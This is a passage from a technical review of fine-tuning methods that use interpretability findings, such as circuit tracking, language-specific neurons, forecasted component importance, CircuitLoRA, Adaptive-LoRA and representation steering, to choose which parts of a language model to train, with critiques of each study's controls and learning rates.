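To find a circuit, the researchers patch the connection from component i to component j and measure how much the output changes, which they call I(i→j). They keep connections whose effect exceeds a threshold, then compute three quantities.

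**Circuit distance** measures how far the important connections have moved between two states of the model, θ before training and θ′ after some training:

CD = Σ |I(i→j) at θ − I(i→j) at θ′|

The distance adds up the size of each connection's change in importance, and the researchers scale it to make tasks comparable. Suppose that in the hospital's model one connection falls in importance from 0.6 to 0.1, another rises from 0.1 to 0.7, and the rest stay the same. The distance before scaling is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

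**Circuit stability** measures whether the circuit depends on which examples the researchers use to find it. They draw two random fifths of the task data, s and s′, rank all connections by importance on each, and compute the rank correlation ρ:

CS = E[ρ(C_s, C_s′)]

Here C_s is the circuit found on s, and E is the average over many draws. A high value suggests that the model has converged on one way of doing the task. If both distance and stability are high, the mechanism is stable but has moved to different components.

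**Circuit conflict** measures interference between the target and companion tasks. Counting the components they share would exaggerate it, because sometimes either of two components can do a job and each task could use one of them. The researchers therefore write each circuit as a logical formula, with "and" where the model needs all of several inputs and "or" where any one will do. If Φ_t is the formula for the target and Φ_c the one for the companion,

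CC = min UNSAT(Φ_t ∧ Φ_c)

which is the size of the smallest set of clauses that cannot all be true together.

### Circuits move during training

When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights, the circuits changed substantially. The table covers four tasks on Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 10⁻⁵. In the induction task, the model continues a pattern from its prompt, for example completing "Petunia Durs" after reading "Vernon Dursley". In the reversal task, it has to give a list in reverse order. FEVER and zsRE test factual knowledge, such as which country a village is in.

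| Task | Attention distance | Feed-forward distance | Attention stability | Feed-forward stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversal | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention components moved about two to three times as far as feed-forward ones, and skills such as induction caused more movement than facts. The researchers suggest that feed-forward blocks move less because they contain far more parameters, which makes their knowledge harder to shift. On the pronoun task, however, the feed-forward components moved slightly further than attention (0.95 against 0.89).

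More training data didn't keep the circuits in place. On a task that involves identifying an object's recipient, raising the number of examples from 500 to 100,000 improved stability but lowered the attention distance only from 1.57 to 1.50. Circuits moved even when the model trained on 500 examples that it already answered correctly. Adding companion tasks increased the movement, from 1.43 with none to 1.85 with ten.

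These results weaken the claim that researchers can find the right components before training. A circuit that describes the original model well may be inaccurate after training, so a team may freeze components that training would have used.

### Identified components against random ones

The main experiment on Mistral-7B compared updating all the weights with updating only 800 components that circuit discovery had identified, roughly a fifth of the total. A control updated 800 components drawn at random, with the same proportion of attention and feed-forward matrices.

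Training only the identified components gave better accuracy and less conflict than training everything, but it had no substantial advantage over training randomly chosen ones. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from training fewer parameters, which may make optimisation easier, and depends little on which components are trained.

Restricted training also changed the circuits more than full training did. This fits the researchers' explanation that the frozen components included some the model needed, so training had to compensate by changing the components that weren't frozen.

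Results for unlearning were more mixed. Other researchers have reported large advantages from training only the identified components for unlearning, and Chen and colleagues suspected that the type of task explained these advantages. They compared unlearning WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on hazardous biology, with unlearning induction. They measured forget efficacy as one minus accuracy on the material to be forgotten, and retained utility as accuracy on OpenBookQA.

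| Task to unlearn | Components trained | Forget efficacy | Retained utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology facts | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology facts | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology facts | Identified | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Identified | 0.955 | 0.367 |

On biology, training the identified components did better than training random ones by 0.020 in forgetting and 0.016 in retained utility. On induction, the differences were 0.003 and 0.008. This fits the idea that localization helps more where circuits stay in the same place, but even the largest difference is small. On biology, full training retained more general ability than training either set of components.

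The results of training on induction alone depend heavily on when accuracy is measured. After seven epochs, accuracy was 67 percent with the identified components and 33 percent with random ones. After ten, it was 89 percent and 92 percent. The researchers report narrow confidence intervals over five seeds, but the final difference is hard to interpret because the gap changed by 37 points within three epochs. For biology alone, they report a clear lead for the identified components.

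Larger circuits did beat random selection. On arithmetic, the researchers varied the number of trained components from 500 to 4,000 and got the best results at 3,000 to 3,500, where the identified components beat random ones by about two percentage points. That is nearly 80 percent of all components, so the method is close to full fine-tuning at that size. Across all sizes, accuracy stayed between 71 and 76 percent for identified components and between 72 and 75 percent for random ones.

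### How far this result reaches

The comparison with random components is the most useful part of the study because both methods trained the same number of matrices under the same conditions. The comparison with full training is weaker. Chen and colleagues searched for a learning rate for each dataset and used 10⁻⁵, but they do not report a separate search for each method. The best rate can change when fewer parameters are trained, so part of the advantage over full training may come from the choice of learning rate. The study also has no comparison with LoRA, which most teams would use instead.

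The experiment is also a poor test of whether localization protects other abilities. In the arithmetic runs, accuracy on OpenBookQA was between 24 and 27 percent with both methods at every circuit size, and guessing on its four-option questions would score 25 percent. Scores this close to chance can't show which method better protects the model's ability on that task.

It is also unclear whether the target task improved. The researchers state that training did not raise accuracy on arithmetic, and they attribute this to conflict between the two objectives. If so, the experiment shows which method does less damage but has little bearing on how best to teach a model something new. However, their statement is hard to reconcile with another of their tables, which lists arithmetic among the tasks that start below 40 percent and reports a gain of 32.57 points under full training with the same companion.

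The method used to find circuits may also matter. On the pronoun task, components found with a gradient-based method gave 91 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for those found with EdgePruning, which the researchers used to track circuits through training. This gap is larger than most of the gaps between identified and random components, so a better discovery method might have given identified components a clearer advantage.

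All the tasks are short, and most have an answer of one or a few words. A clinic note runs to several paragraphs and draws on many skills, so the circuit for producing one would probably be larger and harder to find. The researchers acknowledge that circuit discovery scales badly to very large models and needs clean data.

They also tried selecting components from the circuit that exists after full training, and this did give a substantial advantage. A team cannot use this method directly, because it would have to complete the full training first. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to predict the later circuit (see the next section), but acknowledges that selecting components before tuning is still limited to fairly narrow uses such as unlearning and editing facts.

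### Neurons that respond to one language

Some neurons in language models respond mainly to text in one language, so a team with little Urdu data might hope to improve a model by adjusting only its Urdu neurons. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion) in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*.

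They found the neurons with a measure called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, they recorded how often it was active on Wikipedia text in each language, and divided by the total so that the shares p_l add up to one. The score is

LAPE = −Σ p_l log p_l

where the sum runs over the languages. With seven languages, a neuron that is active equally often in all of them scores log 7, or about 1.95, and a neuron that is active only in Vietnamese scores 0. Low scores therefore mark language-specific neurons. The researchers also tried a second method, which ranks neurons by how often their activation exceeds a high threshold and does not depend on the set of languages compared. The two methods picked largely different neurons, which is a reason for caution about what either one identifies.

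The researchers trained the models on each task using only English examples and tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in XQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. During the test, the researchers replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with a fixed value, such as their average activation on Wikipedia text in that language.

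On XNLI, the best of these interventions raised accuracy by less than one point. Llama 3.1 went from 70.0 to 70.4 percent in Urdu and from 75.0 to 75.2 percent in Hindi, while every intervention in the main comparison lowered its score in Vietnamese. These scores are the best from several values tried on the test data, so the true gains are probably even smaller.

Results on XQuAD were much less stable. In Chinese, setting neurons found by the threshold method to their average activation raised the share of exactly correct answers from 56 to 61 percent. The same intervention on neurons found by LAPE cut that share to 10 percent. Mondal and colleagues suspect that the neurons also help with the task, so overwriting them destroys information the model needs.

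They then trained these neurons using LoRA, with a mask that blocked changes to the other neurons in the feed-forward layers. They published these results for XNLI but not for XQuAD. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1, using neurons found by LAPE except in the random control.

| Trained parts | Vietnamese (%) | Hindi (%) | Urdu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| Attention and English neurons | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
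| Attention and target-language neurons | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Attention and both sets | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
| Attention and random neurons | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

Training selected neurons did not help, however they were chosen, and random selections did as well as the others. But the researchers also trained the attention layers in every run, and those layers may have learned everything that could be learned from the English examples, in which case training any set of neurons would have added nothing.

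Two other features of the design may have hidden a benefit. The learning rate for XNLI was 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lowest rate in the search suggested earlier for the hospital team, so the neurons may hardly have changed. The training text was also entirely in English. A neuron that is rarely active on English text contributes little to the model's output on that text, so it receives only a weak training signal. The study is good evidence against this training setup, but it does not show whether training Urdu neurons on Urdu text would work.

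### Neuron overlap as a guide to prompting

A few months later, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, reported a positive result with neurons that two languages share. Their method chooses a bridge language and names it in the prompt, for instance by asking the model to translate from Arabic to Hebrew via English. It does not train the model or alter its activations.

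For each pair of languages, the researchers found the neurons most often active in both. They measured how strongly the activity of these shared neurons depends statistically on the activity of neurons specific to each candidate bridge language, and chose the bridge with the strongest dependence. On 15 language pairs, with LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, this improved word translation by an average of 6.02 points and reading comprehension by 5.25 points over a prompt without a bridge.

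Most of that gain comes from using a bridge at all. Naming English as the bridge raised accuracy on Arabic to Hebrew from 47.0 to 64.5 percent, and the neuron method also chose English. Twelve of the pairs do not include English, so a team could use English as the bridge for all of them without analyzing neurons. The table compares average gains in word translation on those pairs, calculated from the published results.

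| Model | Always English (points) | Bridge chosen by neurons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | +8.9 | +9.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +5.0 | +4.1 |

Choosing prompts by neuron pattern is better by 0.9 points on one model and worse by 0.9 on the other. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that English is a cost-effective default. Their result is compatible with Mondal and colleagues' negative result, because a neuron pattern can help identify a useful prompt even if changing those neurons has no benefit.

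### Training language neurons directly

*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the best evidence for selective training. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues also used LAPE, but they trained the selected neurons' original weights and froze everything else, including attention. They did this for 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali, using up to 100 million tokens of text in each target language.

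The table shows average scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The target-language tests cover translation, reading comprehension and topic classification, and the tests of general ability are in English. IA³ trains only a small set of multipliers for the model's activations.

| Method | Weights trained | Target languages | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 29.6 | 63.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 11.9 | 25.5 |
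| LoRA | 0.7% | 28.4 | 56.1 |
| IA³ | 0.006% | 30.1 | 63.2 |
| Random neurons | 0.2–1% | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Language neurons | 0.2–1% | 33.0 | 63.0 |

Training only the language neurons scored 3.1 points higher on the target languages and 4.2 points higher on general ability than training an equal number of random neurons. The choice of components appears to matter here, unlike in the main experiment by Chen and colleagues.

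The advantage of training the language neurons over random ones came mainly from reading comprehension and topic classification. On the four translation tests, the two approaches differed by only 0.3 points on average. In reading comprehension, training the language neurons gave a score of 66.8 percent, close to the original model's 66.5, while training random neurons lowered it to 59.8. In topic classification, training the language neurons raised the score from 40.9 to 44.9 percent, while training random ones lowered it to 34.1. Selection therefore helped mainly by preventing damage, although it also improved classification. This is stronger evidence that selective training spares other abilities than that it teaches the task better.

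Gurgurov and colleagues spread the neurons in their random control evenly over the layers, whereas the language neurons sit mostly in the later ones. The control therefore doesn't rule out that later layers are simply safer to train. A fairer control would draw as many random neurons from each layer as there are language neurons in it. If training those worked equally well, a team could train some late neurons and skip the search for language neurons.

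The other baselines also look weak. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both left the model worse at the target languages than it was before, which suggests the settings were unsuitable. LoRA used the same learning rate as the neuron method, 10⁻⁴, and the batch size in the main setup was only two. The researchers tested LoRA and full fine-tuning on Llama alone, so the other two models have only the random control for comparison. Results also varied by language. On Mistral Nemo, training the language neurons raised the average score by 17.7 points for Maltese but lowered it by 2.4 for Slovenian.

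Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the earlier negative result partly to the fact that the study trained LoRA modules instead of the neurons' own weights, and tested languages that already have plenty of data. The training text probably matters at least as much, since Gurgurov and colleagues trained neurons on text in the language for which those neurons are active. Their success with feed-forward neurons also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that feed-forward circuits change less during training, although neither study tests that connection directly.

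The hospital's problem looks more like induction than like learning Maltese, because the model has to copy a word from the transcript into the note. Attention heads typically do this, and attention circuits moved most in training. The section on representations covers LoFiT, which selects attention heads and trains edits to their outputs. If the team still wants to try selective training, its random control should have the same number of components of each type in each layer as the selected set.

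## Predicting which components a task will need after training

The hospital group might also want its model to write each allergy as a code from a list that only its own clinics use. The list was not in the model's training data, so the model has no mechanism for the task. Patching would find only components that do related work, such as copying drug names into the note. The team needs to know which components will matter after training, but the usual methods examine only existing mechanisms.

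In *Beyond Static Interpretability* (August 2026), Chen, Zhu and Wang use the original model and a very short training run to estimate how important each component will be after fine-tuning. All three also worked on the study of moving circuits in the previous section.

### From a short trial run to a forecast

The method builds on attribution patching, a quick estimate of what activation patching would find. It needs pairs of inputs, such as a sum and an altered version of it. For a component with activation A, the estimated effect is

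E ≈ [A(original) − A(altered)] · ∂f/∂A

where f measures the output, for instance the model's score for the correct answer, and ∂f/∂A is how quickly f changes with the activation. If A differs by 0.5 between the two inputs and f rises by 0.2 per unit of A, then E is 0.1. Two forward passes and one backward pass give E for every component at once.

E depends on the model's weights θ, which fine-tuning will change. To find the direction of that change, Chen, Zhu and Wang do a trial run on a random 1% of the training data, for one epoch, at 1% of the planned learning rate. This moves the weights slightly, from θ to θ′. With Δθ = θ′ − θ, a first-order expansion gives

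E(θ′) ≈ E(θ) + S(θ)·Δθ

S(θ) is the gradient of E with respect to the weights, so it describes how fast a component's importance changes as training begins. Calculating it exactly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of compute, so the method approximates them with the difference between the gradients of the two models.

The trial run covers only a small part of the distance that full training would. The researchers therefore assume that training continues in the same direction for K times as far, and average the rate of change at the two ends of that path:

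E(after training) ≈ E(θ) + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)]·KΔθ

Suppose a component has an importance of 0.02 in the original model. A step the size of the trial run raises it by 0.001 at the start of the path and by 0.003 at the end. With K = 40, the forecast is 0.02 + ½(0.001 + 0.003) × 40 = 0.10. A component that stays at 0.05 throughout would rank higher in the original model and after the trial run, but lower in the forecast. In the researchers' tests, the term containing K was at least ten times as large as E(θ), so the final ranking depends mostly on the predicted change and very little on a component's current importance.

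The main weakness is the assumption that training moves the weights in a straight line. An appendix supports the extrapolation with an operator from quantum mechanics, but this only provides a way to evaluate S further along that line, and real training can curve away from it. If the assumption does hold, a researcher could get the forecast more simply by setting the weights to θ + KΔθ and running attribution patching on that model directly. The published comparisons do not include this method.

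Choosing K is a second difficulty. The method draws ten values from a range and averages the results. The best range was 10 to 80 for tasks on which the model starts with almost no correct answers, and 0 to 10 for tasks it already does fairly well. Finding these ranges meant checking which forecasts best matched a fully fine-tuned model, so the training that the forecast is supposed to precede had to be done first. A small probe trained to predict K from activations has the same problem, because its training target also came from fully fine-tuned models. A new team could borrow the published ranges, because accuracy depends little on the exact value. On arithmetic, five ways of choosing K gave accuracies between 99.17 and 100 percent.

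The forecast then determines each component's share of the LoRA budget. A component here is one of the four matrices of an attention head or one of the three matrices of a feed-forward block. LoRA ranks range from 1 to 32 and average 8, and components placed higher in the forecast get higher ranks. In another version, the researchers score every weight, train the top 20 percent and freeze the others.

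### Results on arithmetic, logic and language

The main ablation uses Mistral-7B and changes only how the ranks are assigned. The random control shuffles the same set of ranks among the components. "Original model" means attribution patching before any training, and "trial run" means attribution patching on θ′ without extrapolation.

| Basis for selection | Logic (%) | Language understanding (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
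|---|---|---|---|
| None (full training) | 99.73 | 96.33 | 71.83 |
| Random | 99.64 | 96.86 | 76.41 |
| Original model | 99.75 | 96.33 | 83.52 |
| Trial run | 99.96 | 96.21 | 99.60 |
| Forecast | 100.00 | 97.55 | 100.00 |

On arithmetic, the forecast beats random selection by 23.59 points. The trial run alone provides 23.19 of those points, and extrapolation adds the other 0.40. All five methods are within 0.36 points of each other on logic and within 1.34 on language understanding, where random selection beats selection from the original model or the trial run. The large advantage is therefore limited to arithmetic, and a team could get nearly all of it without K or the second-derivative approximation.

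Extrapolation matters more on harder problems. Chen, Zhu and Wang made the arithmetic more difficult by using numbers of up to seven digits and calculations of up to six steps. Accuracy dropped steeply when they selected components from the original model or the trial run, but much less when they used the forecast. They explain that a harder task requires larger changes to the weights, so a model whose weights have barely changed is a worse guide to the final mechanism. This result is the best evidence for the forecast itself. For easy tasks, the researchers recommend the simpler methods when compute is scarce.

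The paper does not correct a discrepancy in its language-understanding scores. The main results table gives 87.55 percent for the forecast that assigns LoRA ranks and 86.31 for the version that selects individual weights. The ablation table gives 97.55 and 96.31, exactly ten points more each, while the logic and arithmetic scores agree. The ablation may cover only SST-2, the task of judging the sentiment of film reviews, since an appendix gives 97.55 for SST-2 alone. But it would then be a strange coincidence for both scores to differ from the five-task average by exactly ten points. The difference could also be a typing error. Either way, the language-understanding scores from the two tables should not be compared with each other.

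It is also unclear how well the forecast identifies the right components. On four small tasks, 28 to 36 percent of its top 50 components were also in the top 50 of the fully fine-tuned model, compared with 18 to 24 percent for selection from the original model and 18 to 22 percent for selection after the trial run. The trial run brings the ranking hardly any closer to that of the fully fine-tuned model on these tasks, although it raised arithmetic accuracy by 16 points. It may find components that learn quickly, whether or not ordinary training would have relied on them.

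### Whether a learning-rate search would close the gap

Chen, Zhu and Wang trained every method for three epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. That rate is ordinary for full fine-tuning but low for LoRA, which usually needs a rate about ten times higher. When Thinking Machines searched over learning rates for each setup, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. If the rate is too low, training may be unfinished after three epochs. Giving a high rank to the components that learn fastest could then speed up training, and a method that does this would look much better than one that needed more time or a higher rate.

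The random control does not rule this out. It uses the same learning rate and the same set of ranks, so it shows that the choice of components matters at 10⁻⁵, but random selection might also reach 100 percent at 10⁻⁴. The tuning experiments on LoRA variants showed that a method's lead at one learning rate can vanish when the rate is tuned separately for each method.

The arithmetic scores also suggest a training problem. In the ablation of the version that selects individual weights, full training scores 15.66 percent on arithmetic. In the table above it scores 71.83 percent, although the researchers describe both as standard full-parameter fine-tuning. Each question has seven options, so guessing would score about 14 percent. The questions look fairly easy, since two of the seven options in the published examples are strings such as "dnfidlg" rather than numbers. A model still near chance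 after training on 10,000 examples per subtask has probably been trained badly, so its failure is weak evidence about which components the task needs, and it would be a poor reference for choosing K.

A search over learning rates would therefore probably close much of the gap on the standard arithmetic tasks. This is less certain for the harder problems, where the forecast also outperforms the trial run. A team could test this by running uniform LoRA, random selection, the trial run and the forecast at the same eight learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ and comparing each method's best result.

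After training on arithmetic, the forecast has a small lead in general ability over CircuitLoRA, the next-best localization method, averaging 61.48 percent against 59.66 percent on a set of general benchmarks. But the researchers report no such scores for random selection or for the original model, so the comparison does not show that the choice of components protects other abilities.

Every answer in these experiments is a single token, which makes patching easier because there is only one output to measure. But a clinic note contains hundreds of tokens, which may depend on different components. The forecast still gave the best accuracy on five- and six-step arithmetic with LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B, but localization time grew faster than model size.

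### CircuitLoRA and the cost of training twice

CircuitLoRA fine-tunes the model first, so it doesn't need to predict which components the task will use. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on mathematical tasks that it initially did badly. They used a gradient-based method to find the circuit before and after training. The connections between components changed two to three times as much as the set of components did.

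CircuitLoRA adds up the changes in each layer's connections and picks the five layers with the largest totals. It then retrains the model from the start with a higher LoRA rank in those layers. The random control gives the higher rank to five layers chosen at random. The table shows accuracy averaged over five seeds, with rank 32 in the five chosen layers and rank 8 elsewhere.

| Method | Trained share of weights | Sums up to 300 (%) | Number sequences (%) | Average of five tasks (%) |
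|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4 | 83.4 | 89.2 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 80.5 | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| Five random layers | 0.72% | 77.5 | 81.7 | 88.6 |
| CircuitLoRA | 0.72% | 82.7 | 92.2 | 92.6 |

CircuitLoRA beats the random control by 4.0 points on average, and its lead ranges from 0.5 points on multiplication and division to 10.5 on number sequences. It beats rank-32 LoRA by only 0.4 points, but trains less than half as many weights.

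The learning rates make this result hard to interpret. Plain LoRA mostly used 3 × 10⁻⁴. CircuitLoRA used the same rate for most layers, but Wang and colleagues set a separate rate for the five chosen layers on each task. On number sequences, where CircuitLoRA's lead was largest, that rate was 6 × 10⁻⁴, twice plain LoRA's. Wang and colleagues do not report the random control's rates. If the control used 3 × 10⁻⁴ in every layer, some of CircuitLoRA's lead could come from faster training in five layers, and random layers might have benefited from a higher rate too.

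Wang and colleagues also list a larger configuration with rank 64 in the chosen layers and 32 elsewhere, but report fewer trained weights for it than for LoRA with rank 32 everywhere, which is impossible. The reported share of 1.42 percent would fit ranks of 64 and 16.

CircuitLoRA needs a full training run before it can choose any layers, so it doesn't save a team that run. A team with the budget for two runs could instead try two learning rates. The method comes closest to prediction in an experiment on two-step calculations such as (61 − 45) × 45. The researchers chose layers by combining the circuits for addition and subtraction with those for multiplication and division, without first training on the combined task. Accuracy was 65.5 percent, compared with 62.3 for random layers, 64.7 for rank-32 LoRA and 67.2 for layers chosen with the combined task's own circuit. A hospital that already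 had circuits for several simpler steps of its task could choose layers in the same way, though the lead over ordinary LoRA in this experiment was again less than a point.

### Adaptive-LoRA and the effect of switching off a layer

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, return to measuring the original model. The subtitle of their paper mentions path patching, which measures how much of an effect travels along particular connections, and such analysis motivated their method, Adaptive-LoRA. The method itself chooses layers in a simpler way. It sets the output of a layer's attention block to zero and records how much the probability of the model's preferred next token changes. Then it does the same for the feed-forward block. The score of layer l, averaged over the inputs, is

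I_l = |p − p(no attention in l)| + |p − p(no feed-forward in l)|

If removing a layer's attention block lowers the probability of the model's preferred token from 0.8 to 0.5, and removing its feed-forward block lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6, the layer scores 0.5 on that input. Thirty inputs are usually enough, and the calculation takes about a minute or less on one processor. Adaptive-LoRA then trains ordinary LoRA in the highest-scoring layers, often about 30 percent of the total, and freezes the rest.

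The score measures what the model relies on before training, and it uses the model's own prediction even if that prediction is wrong. Zuo and colleagues found that it agreed fairly well with the layers' contributions after LoRA training, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.89, although the argument for forecasting implies that such a score should be misleading for new tasks. This may be because whole layers are easier to predict than single matrices. It could also be because switching off an early layer disturbs every later one, whatever the task. The first three layers were among the seven most important for all four datasets the researchers analyzed.

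In the main experiment, after training on 10,000 commonsense questions at rank 16, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent with LoRA in 8 selected layers and 56.9 percent with LoRA in all 28. The advantage was smaller in larger, newer models. At the same rank, it was 0.0 points for Qwen3-8B and −0.2 for Qwen3-32B. Averaged over three seeds, it was 0.2 points for both. For those models, the benefit is a smaller LoRA file with about the same accuracy.

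Some of the gain on smaller models may come from weak baselines. Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. With LoRA in all layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, raising the rank from 4 to 32 improved accuracy from 48.5 to 60.4 percent. This effect is surprisingly large for such a small dataset, since Thinking Machines found that low-rank adapters fell behind only once the data exceeded their capacity. A learning rate that was too low could explain it, if the higher ranks trained faster.

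Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.9 points averaged over eight tests, but 1.65 of those points come from what looks like a failed run of ordinary LoRA on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Ordinary LoRA scored 60.6 percent on PIQA at rank 16, but 76.0 at rank 8 and 74.2 at rank 32. Separate runs with three seeds do support gains of 1.2 to 1.6 points on several models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, but they still use only one learning rate.

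Zuo and colleagues compared the layers they selected with random layers in a 36-layer model, mainly by perplexity on a set of Chinese instructions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Layers trained | First layers | Random | Last layers | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.06 | 24.62 | 24.86 | 21.05 |
| 8 | 17.32 | 19.48 | 19.79 | 17.11 |
| 12 | 14.06 | 16.42 | 15.00 | 12.32 |
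| 28 | 6.55 | 7.30 | 8.04 | 6.97 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

The selected layers clearly beat random ones at 12 layers, but at 4 or 8, training the first few layers worked almost as well and required no measurements. Training every layer gave by far the best perplexity, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy results, where training 8 layers beat training all 28. In the only accuracy comparison with random selection, the selected layers scored 75.2 percent and the random ones 70.2, but the researchers do not say which dataset the random run trained on or how many random selections they tried.

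### Allocating ranks without interpretability

Researchers had been distributing LoRA ranks unevenly for years before these methods, mostly using gradients. According to He and colleagues, AdaLoRA scores a weight w with gradient g as |w·g|, a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. AdaLoRA starts with more rank than it needs and cuts the least important parts during training. GoRA computes gradients once on a small part of the data and sets the ranks before training. *RSRA* (2026) describes a method that uses activations and also sets the ranks before training. The method divides the rank budget among layers using a score for how broadly each layer's activations spread over different directions, then divides each layer's share among its matrices using a sensitivity score.

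None of these methods requires finding a circuit, but their scores are hard to interpret. *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that it is unclear how to compare importance scores between layers or separate a real signal from the optimizer's random noise.

Using gradients to give LoRA matrices different ranks may achieve little. *FIM-LoRA* (Sathyavageeswaran, 2026) ran eight small batches of training data through the model, averaged the squared gradients of each LoRA matrix B, and gave matrices with larger averages a higher rank. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, this scored 88.60 over three seeds, compared with 88.67 for equal ranks and 88.54 for random ranks with the same total budget. On commonsense questions with LLaMA-3-8B, it scored 68.47 percent, compared with 68.74 for equal ranks. Following the gradient scores more closely,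 by letting ranks fall as low as 1, reduced accuracy to 67.01 percent.

Uneven ranks may do worse still in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own answers. In *When Gradient Importance Lies*, Sawant (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on school mathematics. Equal ranks scored 74.5 percent, ranks proportional to the gradients 70.0, and the same ranks shuffled among the layers 67.5, but with one seed and 200 test questions, the differences could be noise. Layers with a higher rank also went on to receive a larger share of the gradient, even when Sawant had assigned the ranks at random (the correlation was 0.97). A researcher who gives some components a high rank and later finds them important may therefore be measuring the effect of that decision.

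The table compares the main results. The tasks and models differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Basis for selection | Method (%) | Random control (%) | No selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Static Interpretability* | Forecast of causal effects | 100.0 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| CircuitLoRA | Circuit changes after training | 92.6 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Adaptive-LoRA | Switching off parts of layers | 59.1 | not in this test | 56.9 |
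| FIM-LoRA | Squared gradients | 88.6 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Sawant | Gradient size | 70.0 | 67.5 | 74.5 |

The studies report gains for the methods based on causal measurements but not for the two based on gradients. Causal analysis may capture something that gradients miss, but differences in training settings could also explain the results. FIM-LoRA and its baseline used learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, which are more typical for LoRA than the 10⁻⁵ used for the largest gain in the table. None of these studies tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The large re-evaluation by Lee and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because none of its nine LoRA variants allocates ranks by importance.

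The two families of methods also compute similar scores. Attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the difference between two activations, while AdaLoRA multiplies a gradient by a weight. Unlike AdaLoRA, attribution patching uses a pair of contrasting inputs, which is meant to separate the components that do the task from those that merely affect the output. Making good pairs takes work. For sums, a researcher can change a number, but for clinic notes, someone has to write transcripts that differ only in the relevant detail.

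To test whether this extra information is worth having, a researcher could use the same trial run and the same set of ranks for every method, changing only the score that decides which component gets which rank. The researcher would compare the forecast with squared gradients, the amount each component's weights moved during the trial run, and a random order that keeps the same ranks within each layer and type of matrix. Each method, and a baseline that gives every component the same rank, would need its own search over learning rates and several seeds. The tasks should be hard enough that no method reaches 100 percent, and some should require long answers. If the forecast still gave the best results, the causal analysis would have added useful information. If ranking components by how far their weights moved did equally well, a team could keep the trial run and skip the patching.

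## Training or steering internal representations in place of weights

The methods in the last two sections use findings about a model's internals to decide which weights to train. A developer can also freeze every weight and change the activations while the model runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) argues that this is a form of model adaptation, like fine-tuning and prompting. It also notes that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another or with prompts, and rarely with fine-tuning. The existing comparisons with LoRA often use very little training data, the setting in which steering should compare best.

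### From a fixed vector to a learned edit

The simplest kind of steering replaces an activation h with

h + αv

where v is a direction, usually computed from contrasting examples, and α is a strength that the developer finds by trying several values. The model then gets the same push at every token, whatever the text is about.

LoReFT, the low-rank form of representation fine-tuning, makes the change depend on the activation:

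h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

For an activation h with d numbers, R is an r × d matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Rh gives r coordinates of h, and Wh + b gives their new values. Rᵀ converts the difference into a change to h that leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Training fits R, W and b to example answers, using the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning.

In an example with a two-number activation and r = 1, let R = (0.6, 0.8), W = (1, 0) and b = 4. For h = (3, 4), the current coordinate is Rh = 5 and the target is Wh + b = 3 + 4 = 7. The edit adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which gives (4.2, 5.6). For h = (5, 0), the coordinate is 3 and the target is 9, so the edit adds (3.6, 4.8). Fixed steering with v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2 would add (1.2, 1.6) to both activations.

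LoReFT trains 2rd + r parameters at each intervention point, where r is the rank and d is the width of the representation. LoRA trains 2rd parameters for a d × d weight matrix, so a single LoReFT edit is no smaller than a single LoRA update of equal rank. LoReFT saves parameters by intervening in fewer places and using lower ranks.

### The original results and later tests

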